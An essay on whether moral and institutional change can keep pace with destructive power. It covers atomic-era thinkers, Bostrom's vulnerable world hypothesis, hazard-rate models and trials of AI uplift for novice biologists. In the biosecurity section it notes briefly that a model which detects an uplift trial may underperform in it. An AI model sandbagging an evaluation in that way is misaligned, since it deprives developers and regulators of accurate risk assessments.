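# Can AI help moral and institutional change outpace the growth of destructive capability?

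## The question and where it comes from

Scientists and philosophers have asked since the atomic bombings of 1945 whether moral and institutional change can keep pace with the growth of destructive power. Technical knowledge accumulates, because engineers build on earlier work and published methods are seldom lost. Motives do not obviously accumulate in the same way, since every child has to learn patience and fairness from the beginning. Institutions can also change slowly, as when governments take years to agree on a treaty. If destructive power compounds while the restraints on it improve slowly, someone will eventually have the means to cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards to prevent it. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now part of this discussion, both as a source of new destructive power and as a possible aid to better judgement and faster institutions.

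Destructive capability combines how much harm an actor could do with the means available to it and how many actors have such means. A person can do far more harm with a lorry than with a bicycle, so a town's destructive capability rises when its vehicles get heavier and also when more people have access to lorries. A disposition is a lasting tendency to feel or act in a certain way, such as a driver's habit of letting other cars merge even when nobody is watching. An institution is a lasting set of rules with some way of upholding them, such as the traffic code, which has police, fines and courts behind it. The code also restrains drivers who would never let anyone merge by choice, and much of the debate is about how far that sort of restraint can go.

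Moral change is a lasting shift in what people judge right or in how they treat others. Moral progress is moral change for the better, so identifying it requires a standard for what counts as better. Suppose fewer parents in a country think it right to smack a child than in the previous generation. A survey could establish that this moral change happened, but not that smacking children is wrong, as calling the change progress implies.

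### From the atomic bomb to the "wisdom race"

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell began writing about the bomb three days after Hiroshima, and learned of the attack on Nagasaki partway through. Russell (1945), in *The Atomic Bomb*, described a scientific triumph combined with "political and moral failure" and called for new political thinking. He wanted an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs, control of all uranium, and enough armed force to keep both. He thought neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would agree to it. His fallback was for America to use its temporary lead to impose disarmament on almost everyone else, through one or two short wars if necessary, but he expected the American government to refuse that too.

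Albert Einstein at first argued, in *Control of Atomic Bomb* (October 1945), that war was bound to come as long as powerful sovereign nations existed, and that the bomb had only made an existing problem more urgent. By May 1946 he was telegraphing several hundred prominent Americans to ask for $200,000 for a public campaign. The *New York Times* report of the appeal, reprinted in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 25. maj 1946*, contains the line later writers quote most, that the atom had "changed everything save our modes of thinking".

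Einstein's views on what people should think are less familiar. In an interview that June, *The Real Problem Is in the Hearts of Men*, he called a world authority and an eventual world state necessary for survival and said the only defence against the bomb lay in "law and order". But he also said that it is easier to denature plutonium (spoil it for use in weapons) than to denature the evil in human beings, and that the real problem is in people's minds and hearts. He was asking for both a change of law and a change of heart, which are different remedies. So far as he said which should come first, it was public opinion, because he thought diplomats ultimately depend on what ordinary people decide "in the village square".

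Russell, Einstein and nine other signatories warned in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) that a hydrogen bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb could already be built, and that a war with such bombs might end the human race. They did not think banning the weapons would be enough, because both sides would start making them again as soon as war broke out. They called for abolishing war itself, which they said would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty".

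All of this concerned states. George Orwell had already noticed that destructive capability also depends on how many actors have it. In *You and the Atomic Bomb*, he counted five states able to wage war on a grand scale in 1939 and three by 1945. He expected the number to keep falling unless someone discovered a way of fighting that did not need huge industrial plants.

The worry takes its current name from the physicist Max Tegmark. *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (Tegmark, 2016) describes a race between the growing power of technology and the growing wisdom with which people manage it. He argues that power grows exponentially because people can use a technology that is twice as powerful to design another that is twice as powerful again, which makes each gain proportional to the power they already have. He gives no such mechanism for the growth of wisdom, and he measures neither power nor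 wisdom.

Tegmark attributes the lag in wisdom to incentives. Climate change, overfishing and arms races are what game theorists call bad Nash equilibria, in which no party does better by changing course alone, although all would do better if they changed together. Evolution gave people compassion and other traits that help them cooperate. When new technology made those traits insufficient, he says, earlier societies added peer pressure, laws and economic systems. A good deal of what his essay calls "wisdom" therefore lies in institutions rather than in individual minds.

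Brian Tomasik made a related case a little earlier, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). He asks the reader to imagine medieval people racing to the verge of building general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly along the way, but they would lack the centuries of political and philosophical learning that followed the Middle Ages. On this view, what matters is how much wisdom a society has when a given capability arrives, and a society could improve faster than ever and still have too little. Tomasik assumes that norms and institutions improve almost steadily over time. Without that assumption, waiting is much less attractive, and he concedes that conditions might get worse in the meantime.

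A recent restatement comes from *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026), which cites Tegmark and describes a "pacing problem", a term it traces to earlier writing on technology and law. The paper describes AI development as exponential and institutional oversight as linear. It also connects the problem to the Collingridge dilemma: early in a technology's life people can still change it but cannot foresee its effects, and by the time the effects are plain, it has become too hard to change. The contrast between exponential development and linear oversight is a premise of the paper. Its review of 130 empirical studies examines safeguards for AI and whether developers comply with them, but not the speed of institutions.

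People who run AI companies now talk in much the same way. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that social and political systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive. He also fears something close to the reversal Orwell described. Amodei argues that few people have both the motive and the ability to cause mass destruction, because those skilled enough to release a plague usually have careers and a lot to lose. An AI system that walks an unskilled person through the work would remove that protection. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, because they act so slowly.

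The same people have begun to ask whether the growth of AI capability could slow down. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). At the end of November he announced that Anthropic would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. On the same day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, notes the irony of this coming from the head of one of the biggest AI labs.

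### When one mistake may be final

Societies mostly improve by making mistakes and learning from them. Tegmark gives the examples of fire, which led to alarms and extinguishers, and the car, which led to driving schools, seat belts and airbags. For this to work, people have to survive the accident, somebody has to trace its cause, and a new rule or device has to spread before the same accident happens too many more times. This happens constantly with car crashes, but it can't happen after a mistake that destroys civilisation, because nobody would be left to use the lesson.

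The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this argument in 2002. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically cut down its potential. Trial and error cannot manage such risks, so people have to foresee them and pay for prevention before anything has happened. He adds that existing norms and institutions may be a poor guide, since they grew up around hazards that came again and again and left survivors: dangerous animals, epidemics, even world wars. Fear itself may be badly adjusted to a kind of disaster that no one has ever seen. And safety from extinction is a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they helped to pay, so each country has a reason to leave the cost to the others. (Bostrom later developed part of this into his hypothesis of a "vulnerable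 world", in which some discovery makes devastation likely unless institutions change first.)

Foresight alone does not solve the problem. People predicted the nuclear arms race, as Bostrom notes, and it happened anyway. Russell, for example, wrote in August 1945 that each side would distrust the other and so insist on keeping the means to exterminate it. Tegmark's diagnosis fits this better than ignorance does.

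The strength of the argument depends on which mistakes are final, and opinions on that have varied. In 1945 neither Russell nor Einstein thought atomic war would be final. Russell expected small farming communities to survive, as in the Dark Ages. Einstein thought perhaps two-thirds of humanity might die, but enough thinking people and books would remain to start again. Ten years later, after the hydrogen bomb had been developed, both signed a statement that human extinction was quite possible. Bostrom does not count a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as an existential risk, however terrible it would be.

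The sociologist Steve Fuller, in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, rejects the category almost entirely. He thinks people are not powerful enough to build a weapon that kills everyone, and that they can recover from their errors. If he is right, people can still learn from their mistakes, though those mistakes might kill more people than anyone would knowingly accept.

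Near misses are a partial exception, since people live to study them. Tegmark says the world has come close to accidental nuclear war more than a dozen times, and people could in principle have learned from each of those occasions what they would have learned too late from a real war. But people can learn from a near miss only if they find out about it and believe it, and a new technology may not produce one before its first disaster.

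### Four claims

Discussions of the race often run together four claims that need separate evidence:

1. Human dispositions are fixed.
2. Human dispositions can change.
3. Institutions can restrain people whose dispositions do not change.
4. AI can speed up either kind of change, in dispositions or in institutions.

Hardly anyone in this literature defends the strict view that dispositions are fixed, which appears mainly as an objection. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik raises it against his own proposals, saying that working on hearts and minds looks naive because economic competition, power politics and "caveman emotions" drive the future. He grants that much of the future is out of anyone's control, but answers that the founders of the major religions changed history in ways that were not inevitable. Einstein's remark about plutonium sounds as if he thought dispositions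 were fixed, but his campaign would have made no sense if he had believed that. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu take an intermediate position, holding that evolved moral psychology is badly suited to modern technology but can be changed, perhaps by biomedical means.

The claim about institutions can hold whether or not people's dispositions improve, which is a large part of its appeal. Russell blamed humanity's "evil passions" but did not argue that they had to disappear before there could be peace. He wanted an authority strong enough to make them matter less. Tegmark can likewise stay neutral on whether people become kinder, since stronger incentives would also work on unkind people.

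Still, institutions depend on the people who create and run them. A speed camera restrains reckless drivers only if the council votes to install it and nobody bribes the operator. Russell feared that his own scheme was utopian because the states that would have to create the authority were the ones it would bind. So a person can accept that institutions generally restrain the unwilling but doubt that they will do so here, where the unwilling are also the founders. Another reason for doubt is that many separate problems delay institutions, from slow negotiation to missing expertise.

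The claim about AI covers several different uses. An AI advisor is an AI system that a person consults about what to do or think, including on moral questions. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to tell a friend about her husband's affair is using one. A deliberation tool is software that helps a group exchange reasons, find common ground or reach a decision. Neighbours quarrelling over parking permits might use one to sort their comments and find proposals both sides can accept. A value-aligned institution is one whose rules, and any AI that applies them, reliably serve the considered values of the people it governs. A housing list would be a small example if it put families in the greatest need first, residents on reflection wanted that, and neither a clerk nor a program let anyone jump the queue.

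Someone can accept one of these uses without accepting the others. Amin and colleagues want automated checks on AI that run as fast as companies deploy it, so they accept that software can speed up institutions. But they distinguish sharply between calculation, which machines do, and judgement about what ought to happen, which they leave to humans. They would presumably resist an AI advisor that claimed moral authority. Tomasik observed in 2013 that some technologies, such as the internet and Wikipedia, spread wisdom faster, and a hopeful reader could extend the point to AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, holds that the size of the risk from AI depends on the choices of those who build it and the societies that govern it, rather than being fixed in advance.

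None of these positions implies that moral and institutional change will catch up. AI could speed up moral change for the worse as well as for the better. Even if AI makes courts, treaties and public debate work faster, destructive capability could still stay ahead, because the same systems help the people who design weapons.

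## What it would mean for moral change to outpace destructive power

Judging whether moral change is ahead of destructive capability requires a common scale. One such scale is the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. It depends on both weapons and motives.

### A model with three rates

A very simple model of the hazard rate multiplies the number of actors able to cause a catastrophe by the yearly chance that each tries and the chance that nobody stops the attempt. Suppose a thousand people could release a devastating pathogen, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying in any year, and the authorities fail to stop one attempt in ten. The hazard rate is then 1,000 × 0.00001 × 0.1, which is 0.1% a year.

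Now let the number of capable actors grow at a rate g, while willingness to try declines at a rate m and failures to stop attempts decline at a rate r. Moral change works mainly through m. Institutions work mainly through r, although a treaty that keeps plutonium scarce also lowers g, and a law that deters people raises m. If today's hazard is h, the hazard after t years is

h × exp((g − m − r) × t),

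where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

Each short stretch of time multiplies the chance of having survived so far by slightly less than one. Over a whole period, these factors multiply to exp(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, the sum of the hazard over all the years in the period. So there is some chance of surviving indefinitely only if H stays below some fixed limit however long the period is.

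If m + r is greater than g, the hazard shrinks by the same proportion each year, its sum H over the entire future is h/(m + r − g), and the chance of surviving forever is exp(−h/(m + r − g)). If m + r equals g, the hazard stays at h, H grows without limit, and the chance of survival falls towards zero. If m + r is less than g, it falls faster. So "outpacing" destructive capability means that m + r exceeds g, and moral change does not have to achieve this alone.

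| Net change in the hazard rate | Chance of surviving 100 years | 300 years | For ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls 1% a year | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Falls 0.1% a year | 91% | 77% | 37% |
| Stays the same | 90% | 74% | 0% |
| Rises 1% a year | 84% | 15% | 0% |

The table starts from a hazard of 0.1% a year, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) also use for the present day in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They chose it to match a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern, and it is more a convention than a measurement. If the hazard falls by a net 1% a year, H is 0.001/0.01, or 0.1, and the long-run chance of survival is exp(−0.1), or about 90%. If it rises by a net 1% a year, the chance of survival is 84% after one century and 15% after three. Survival over the first century is fairly similar in every row, so a century without catastrophe would be weak evidence about which row applies.

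Delay lowers the chance of surviving for ever. If the hazard rises by 1% a year for fifty years before it starts to fall by 1% a year, that chance drops from 90% to 79%. If the hazard rises for a hundred years first, the chance drops to 64%.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) presents a similar model with two terms, the number of actors who control a means of ending civilisation and the chance per year that each uses it. Median survival in years is about 0.7 divided by the product of the two. A median that would be 600 years with a constant number of actors falls to about 190 if that number grows by 1% a year. To estimate roughly how many actors a future genetic technique might empower, Sotos counted about 180,000 people who had written at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years. If all of them could end civilisation, a median survival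 of at least a century would require each to have less than about a 1 in 26 million chance per year of doing it.

The three-rate model has a term for stopping attacks but none for defences that limit the damage afterwards, such as vaccines or stored food, and it treats every catastrophe as equally bad. It also assumes that its rates are constant and independent of each other, although the same technology can raise both the number of capable actors and the ability to stop them. Willingness will not fall by 1% a year for ever, and if the hazard levels off at even a tiny value, H grows without limit. Even so, with a floor of 0.01% a year, the median survival time would be nearly 7,000 years.

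One-off shocks matter more. Suppose a discovery multiplies the number of capable actors by a hundred overnight, raising the hazard from 0.1% to 10% a year. If the hazard then fell by a net 1% a year, it would take 460 years to return to its old level, and the chance of surviving that long would be less than 1 in 10,000.

Actors also influence each other. One attack may inspire imitators, and states arm because their rivals do. If attempts come in clusters, the same average number leaves more years without any, which helps when a single success is fatal. But a cluster may also overwhelm the people trying to stop the attempts.

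### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's main worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is a sudden jump in what people can destroy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

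Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

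The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. First, states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. Second, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are involved. Third, actors have the usual wide range of human motives. Many care a lot about money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

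A civilisation has a type 1 vulnerability when mass destruction is so easy that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly bring it about. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A more destructive weapon could be harder to make and still create this vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small bomb, most cities would probably escape destruction. If the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions, he expects civilisation would last only a few years, since groups such as Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda have already sought biological and nuclear weapons.

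Type 2a involves powerful actors, usually states, that can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do it. The example is a Cold War in which whichever side struck first could destroy the other's missiles and come through fairly well. Neither government would need to want a war, because fear of the other's first strike would be enough. In type 2b, a great many people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up. Global warming would qualify if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is. (Bostrom adds a type 0 for pure accidents, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet.)

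Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) gives the name "Friendly World Hypothesis" to the rival view that it is extremely unlikely that people will ever reach capabilities that make ruin nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. He believed something like this for most of his life and now doubts it. In his experience, many technology enthusiasts treat it as obvious and never argue for it.

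Nielsen also explains why evidence is hard to get. The hypothesis covers all possible future technologies, and the danger of each depends on its surroundings. Fire is much less of a threat in a city with fire-retardant materials and a fire brigade. Our survival so far is not very reassuring either, because people who understand chemistry or biology can search for dangerous configurations that would almost never arise by chance. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium under a thin oxide coat. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but once they learned enough chemistry, one of them could perhaps set the whole surface alight. He hasn't done the detailed calculations, but the example only has to be plausible to make his point.

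In principle, Bostrom says, people could stabilise a vulnerable world in four ways:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change the population of actors so that it no longer has the full human range of motives.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

He sees limited promise in restricting technology or changing motives. He thinks policing and governance could deal with most vulnerabilities, though the policing might require constant surveillance of everyone. He leaves open whether that would be worth the dangers. Nielsen suspects there are other solutions.

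### The tail of motives

Of the remedies on this list, changing what people want is the closest to moral change, but Bostrom thinks it would do very little against type 1 vulnerabilities. Some type 1 technologies would let one person devastate civilisation, so reducing the apocalyptic residual from a thousand people to ten would not help. A population may also become kinder on average while its few would-be mass murderers stay the same.

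He thinks halving the apocalyptic residual would cut type 1 risk by perhaps only 5 or 10%. His reason is that nobody knows how destructive the black ball would be. With about eight billion people alive, devastation in his sense means 1.2 billion deaths. That would take 1,200 attackers if each could kill a million people, but only twelve if each could kill a hundred million. A campaign that reduced the number of people in the residual with the means to act from 2,000 to 1,000 would prevent devastation if it took 1,200 attackers, but not if it took twelve.

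In general, halving helps only when the number of attackers required lies between half the residual and the whole of it. Bostrom assumes a log-uniform prior for that number, which means that each order of magnitude (one to ten, ten to a hundred, and so on) is equally likely. A factor of two covers log10 2, or about 0.3, of an order of magnitude. If the possibilities span three orders, the chance that the required number falls in the window is 0.3/3, or 10%. If they span six, it is 5%. (Strictly these are percentage points, but that comes to the same thing when devastation would otherwise be almost certain.)

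Bostrom's figure is consistent with the three-rate model, in which halving everyone's willingness halves the hazard, because the benefit of that halving depends on how high the cumulative hazard already is. If cumulative hazard is 0.1, the chance of catastrophe is 9.5%, and halving the hazard lowers it to 4.9%. If cumulative hazard is 10, the same halving lowers the chance only from 99.995% to 99.3%. A type 1 vulnerability is by definition a case where devastation is extremely likely. Bostrom's figure is therefore a good reason not to rely on moral change once mass destruction has become easy, but it doesn't show that moral change is useless while attempts are still rare and difficult.

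Bostrom himself makes a similar exception. A new technique may require specialised equipment for some years, so only people in a certain kind of laboratory could misuse it. Screening applicants to those laboratories could then noticeably reduce the risk and leave time for other measures.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the membership of the apocalyptic residual changes. He proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant fraction of it, so deradicalisation and resistance to totalitarianism would shrink it. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death, but a novel can't show how large the effect is. By Bostrom's arithmetic, even a programme that halved the residual would remove only a small part of type 1 risk.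 But Ćirković also argues that if heavy surveillance and policing radicalise people, a state loses in m some of what it gains in r.

The arithmetic is much more favourable for type 2a, because moral change does not have to reach a long list of unknown people. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and in some scenarios only two superpowers matter. If one rivalry accounts for half of the hazard, ending it halves the hazard. With a starting hazard of 0.1% and a net fall of 1% a year, that would raise the chance of surviving for ever from 90% to 95%. Each side also fears the other, so a government that becomes less threatening gives its rival less reason to strike first. Bostrom argues that a safe first strike would be far less alarming between two countries that regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do.

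The risk from powerful states could be large. Bostrom cites one estimate that nuclear war between the superpowers was more likely than not during the Cold War. Spread over about 45 years, that is a risk of at least 1.5% a year, though of nuclear war and not necessarily of the end of civilisation. Other scholars he cites, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the risk was always very low. Bostrom admits that making powerful states more peaceable is difficult, but thinks it less difficult than changing almost everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

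Type 2b needs a change in ordinary people, and Bostrom is pessimistic about that too. He imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of their yearly income, but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. Judging by how little most people give to global charity, he guesses that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half the world. If altruism increased so much that it took a saving of 2% instead of 1%, that would prevent disaster only where the saving lay between 1% and 2%. At 3%, enough people would still take the action to devastate civilisation. The charity comparison may be too harsh, since Bostrom notes that people might sacrifice more to avoid contributing to a disaster than to do good.

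These estimates count only the direct effect, in which some actors no longer choose the destructive option. Bostrom allows in a note that if many people became slightly more benevolent, society might move into a more cooperative state that would support stronger institutions. A small gain in m could then produce a larger gain in r. He does not estimate the size of this indirect effect, but it may well matter more than the direct one for whether moral change can keep up.

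### When growth buys safety

The hazard might also fall because people get richer, without anyone becoming a better person. Several economists have built models in which societies buy more safety as they grow richer. In these models the hazard rises and then falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries develop. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds this shift towards safety in standard growth models generally, and cites the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy as a real example.

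Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a world in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology. Faster progress then lowers total risk by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level, provided that very advanced technology is eventually safe. If it isn't, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Permanent stagnation also ends in catastrophe, because even a small risk eventually produces one if it stays constant. They imagine a setback that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoff again.

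The next version of the model includes a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. Technology raises the hazard if the planner does nothing, but the planner could always lower it by holding consumption steady and putting all further gains into safety. The outcome depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is above 1, the planner eventually gives up enough consumption for the hazard to fall exponentially, and long-run survival is possible. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard falls too slowly or levels off, and catastrophe is certain.

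With γ at 1.5 and today's hazard at 0.1%, the hazard in their simulation rises until about 2049, and the chance of long-run survival is 65%. On their settings, the three-rate model gives 64%, with the hazard rising by 2% a year for another 25 years and then falling by about 0.4% a year. A sudden ten-year leap in technology adds only about 0.7 percentage points. They acknowledge that, oddly, the planner spends nothing on existential safety until the hazard is about to fall.

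Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model also includes something close to moral change, which is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. They point out that lowering this rate, and so giving the future more weight, affects safety policy in much the same way as a permanent rise in technology. With the simulation's settings, halving the discount rate eventually cuts the hazard at a given level of wealth by about 43%, whereas doubling wealth cuts it by about 13%.

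Faster growth lowers total risk in these models only under certain conditions. The most relevant here is that safety must speed up along with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. The hazard equals the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is time in years. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, cumulative hazard is finite and survival is possible. If it grows like (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the hazard still falls every year, but so slowly that cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. This closely resembles the old worry that power will outgrow wisdom. If norms and institutions change at the same pace whatever engineers do, accelerating technology can make catastrophe certain when it was previously avoidable.

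It also matters whether the danger comes from having a technology (state risk) or from introducing it (transition risk). State risk adds up with each year spent at a dangerous level. Transition risk adds up with each new invention, like another draw from Bostrom's urn. If the risks from different inventions are independent, introducing the inventions sooner leaves the total transition risk unchanged. If introducing several at once is more dangerous, faster growth increases it. Stopping altogether avoids the remaining transition risks. The revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) combines both kinds of risk and finds that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically positive and may be high.

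This is not a general case against slowing down, although 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article in a business newsletter, took it as one. The best rate can be positive and still be slower than the current rate, and a passage the article quotes says that the best rate can be finite. The 2024 version also warns that it is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies.

Finally, somebody has to choose safety when it becomes affordable. A commenter in a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that fear of conquest can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however rich societies become. I think this is the most serious objection to the Kuznets curve, because type 2a vulnerabilities involve this kind of fear and a planner who acts for everyone has no rivals to fear. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad policy could overturn their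 result, and cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that current policy is far from optimal. Aschenbrenner's original version was more pessimistic in one respect, since it allowed that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research has diminishing returns.

Two papers from late 2026 apply the distinction between state and transition risk to AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* points out that slower research means more months at each level of capability, which adds state risk, but also more time for safety work. Which effect is larger depends on the hazards and on how productive the safety work is. In the baseline of *Agreements Have a Clock*, AI development without deliberate pacing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, to which state and transition risk contribute equally. A year of safety research cuts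 all later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been. During a pause, transition risk stops and state risk falls as safety knowledge grows, whereas in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's stagnation, safety stops improving too. These numbers are calibrated partly to people's judgements of the risk, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't settle it.

### Choosing the order of inventions

If overall speed has such mixed effects, it may be better to change which technologies arrive first. Bostrom calls this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would discourage work on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, which could make bomb material easier to produce, and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. The order matters even if people will eventually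 invent everything they can, because a vaccine is much more useful if it arrives before the pathogen than after it. In the three-rate model, differential development lowers g and raises r.

To do this, people need some idea of what a technology will be like before they have it. Ćirković complains that the urn makes invention look random, and proposes mapping the "tech tree" in advance to find the black balls. Bostrom partly anticipates him by suggesting that the balls' textures may give clues to their colours. But a good map would also be dangerous. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can produce hazardous information, and Nielsen suspects that for some weapons, knowing that an easy recipe exists is almost enough to find it.

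Many technologies are also hard to classify as either protective or dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developing AI for defence may speed up offence too, and cites a study that finds offence currently ahead in biosecurity. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that accelerating defence may be hopeless if some future technologies are much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against. The problem could become acute if technological progress speeds up a lot. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects a technology explosion to raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe significantly for many years, even though technology can also protect people.

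Incentives are another obstacle. Much of safety is a public good, and Nielsen argues that markets supply too little of it and that differential development therefore cannot rely on altruistic researchers alone. He suggests taxing technologies for the harm they impose on others, perhaps including an "AI danger tax", though he notes that future harms are harder to tax than immediate ones. A legislature would have to pass such a tax and an agency would have to collect it, so the order in which technologies are invented depends partly on institutions.

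Bostrom accepts that if destruction keeps its advantage however far technology advances, differential development can only delay the danger. Even a month's delay could matter if a technology adds to the risk every month until defences are ready. The value of a longer delay depends partly on Tomasik's assumption of steady improvement, which in the three-rate model means that m and r are positive.

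## How fast destructive capability is growing

Destructive capability can grow in three ways, each at its own rate. The most damage anyone could do with existing means can increase. The money, time and skilled work needed to do a given amount of damage can fall. The number of states, groups or people able to meet those requirements can rise. In the three-rate model, g covers only the number of actors. The other two still matter, because lower requirements usually bring in more actors, and a more harmful weapon means that fewer of them have to succeed.

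### Nuclear weapons

The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945 released as much energy as about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. In October 1961 the Soviet Union tested one equal to about 50 million tonnes, more than 3,000 times as powerful, which is an average increase of about 66% a year. Nobody has tested a larger bomb since, partly because military planners came to prefer smaller warheads that they could aim accurately. The number of warheads worldwide kept rising until the mid-1980s, when it reached about 70,000, and has since fallen to about 12,000.

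Ownership of nuclear weapons spread much more slowly. One state had them in 1945 and nine had them by 2006, when North Korea carried out its first test. That is growth of less than 4% a year, and the number is still nine. The basic physics has been public for decades, but a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide. The Manhattan Project, America's wartime bomb programme, spent most of its roughly $2 billion on producing this material. Treaties and inspections have also helped keep it scarce.

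Nine states have nuclear weapons, but more could build them. Japan has the plutonium and the engineers to build a bomb but has chosen not to. South Africa built six and dismantled them. So even for nuclear weapons, the number of capable actors is partly a matter of judgement.

### Biological weapons

A germ that spreads from person to person makes its own copies, so the greatest possible harm does not depend on how much material an attacker can produce. Biology also has no equivalent of the uranium enrichment plant. Lack of skill has been a major obstacle, so much recent research measures uplift, or how much better people do with an AI system than with other help, such as the internet.

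AI companies test their models for uplift, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) collects some of the results. Anthropic uses two thresholds. Roughly, CB-1 is for models that could help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 is for those that could help expert teams cause something far worse than past catastrophes. In its 2026 assessments, Anthropic kept CB-1 in force and did not find that a model had crossed CB-2, although in one assessment it called ruling this out "less clear". In another, no single plan was "both highly uplifted and likely to succeed". OpenAI kept its biological rating at High but described the uplift as "modest". These are companies' judgements of their own products, and a model that detects an uplift trial may underperform in it.

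The most informative laboratory evidence comes from a trial by the research group Active Site. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from genetic material. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of the AI group completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

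Those percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as it had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% rate. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group did better in 16 of 17 comparisons on finer measures, though its overall advantage was not statistically significant. The estimated improvement on a typical task was 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from a moderate loss to more than a doubling.

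AI helped novices far more with computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4. (The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio.) The average score on one coding task rose from 0.17 to 0.78, but novices with and without AI scored about the same on a long-answer virology test.

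The gap between the two trials probably comes from tacit skill, which people learn through practice rather than reading, as bakers learn to tell when dough is ready. One of the laboratory trial's researchers, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), notes that OpenAI's o3 model had already beaten 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Even so, good answers apparently did not make novices competent at laboratory work.

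Novices may also be the wrong group to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that someone with basic university training in biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers, and that experts can use AI to work in a neighbouring field. Neither trial tested such people in a laboratory. AI could therefore bring a fairly small group of trained people within reach of a dangerous capability even if trials of novices still found little effect.

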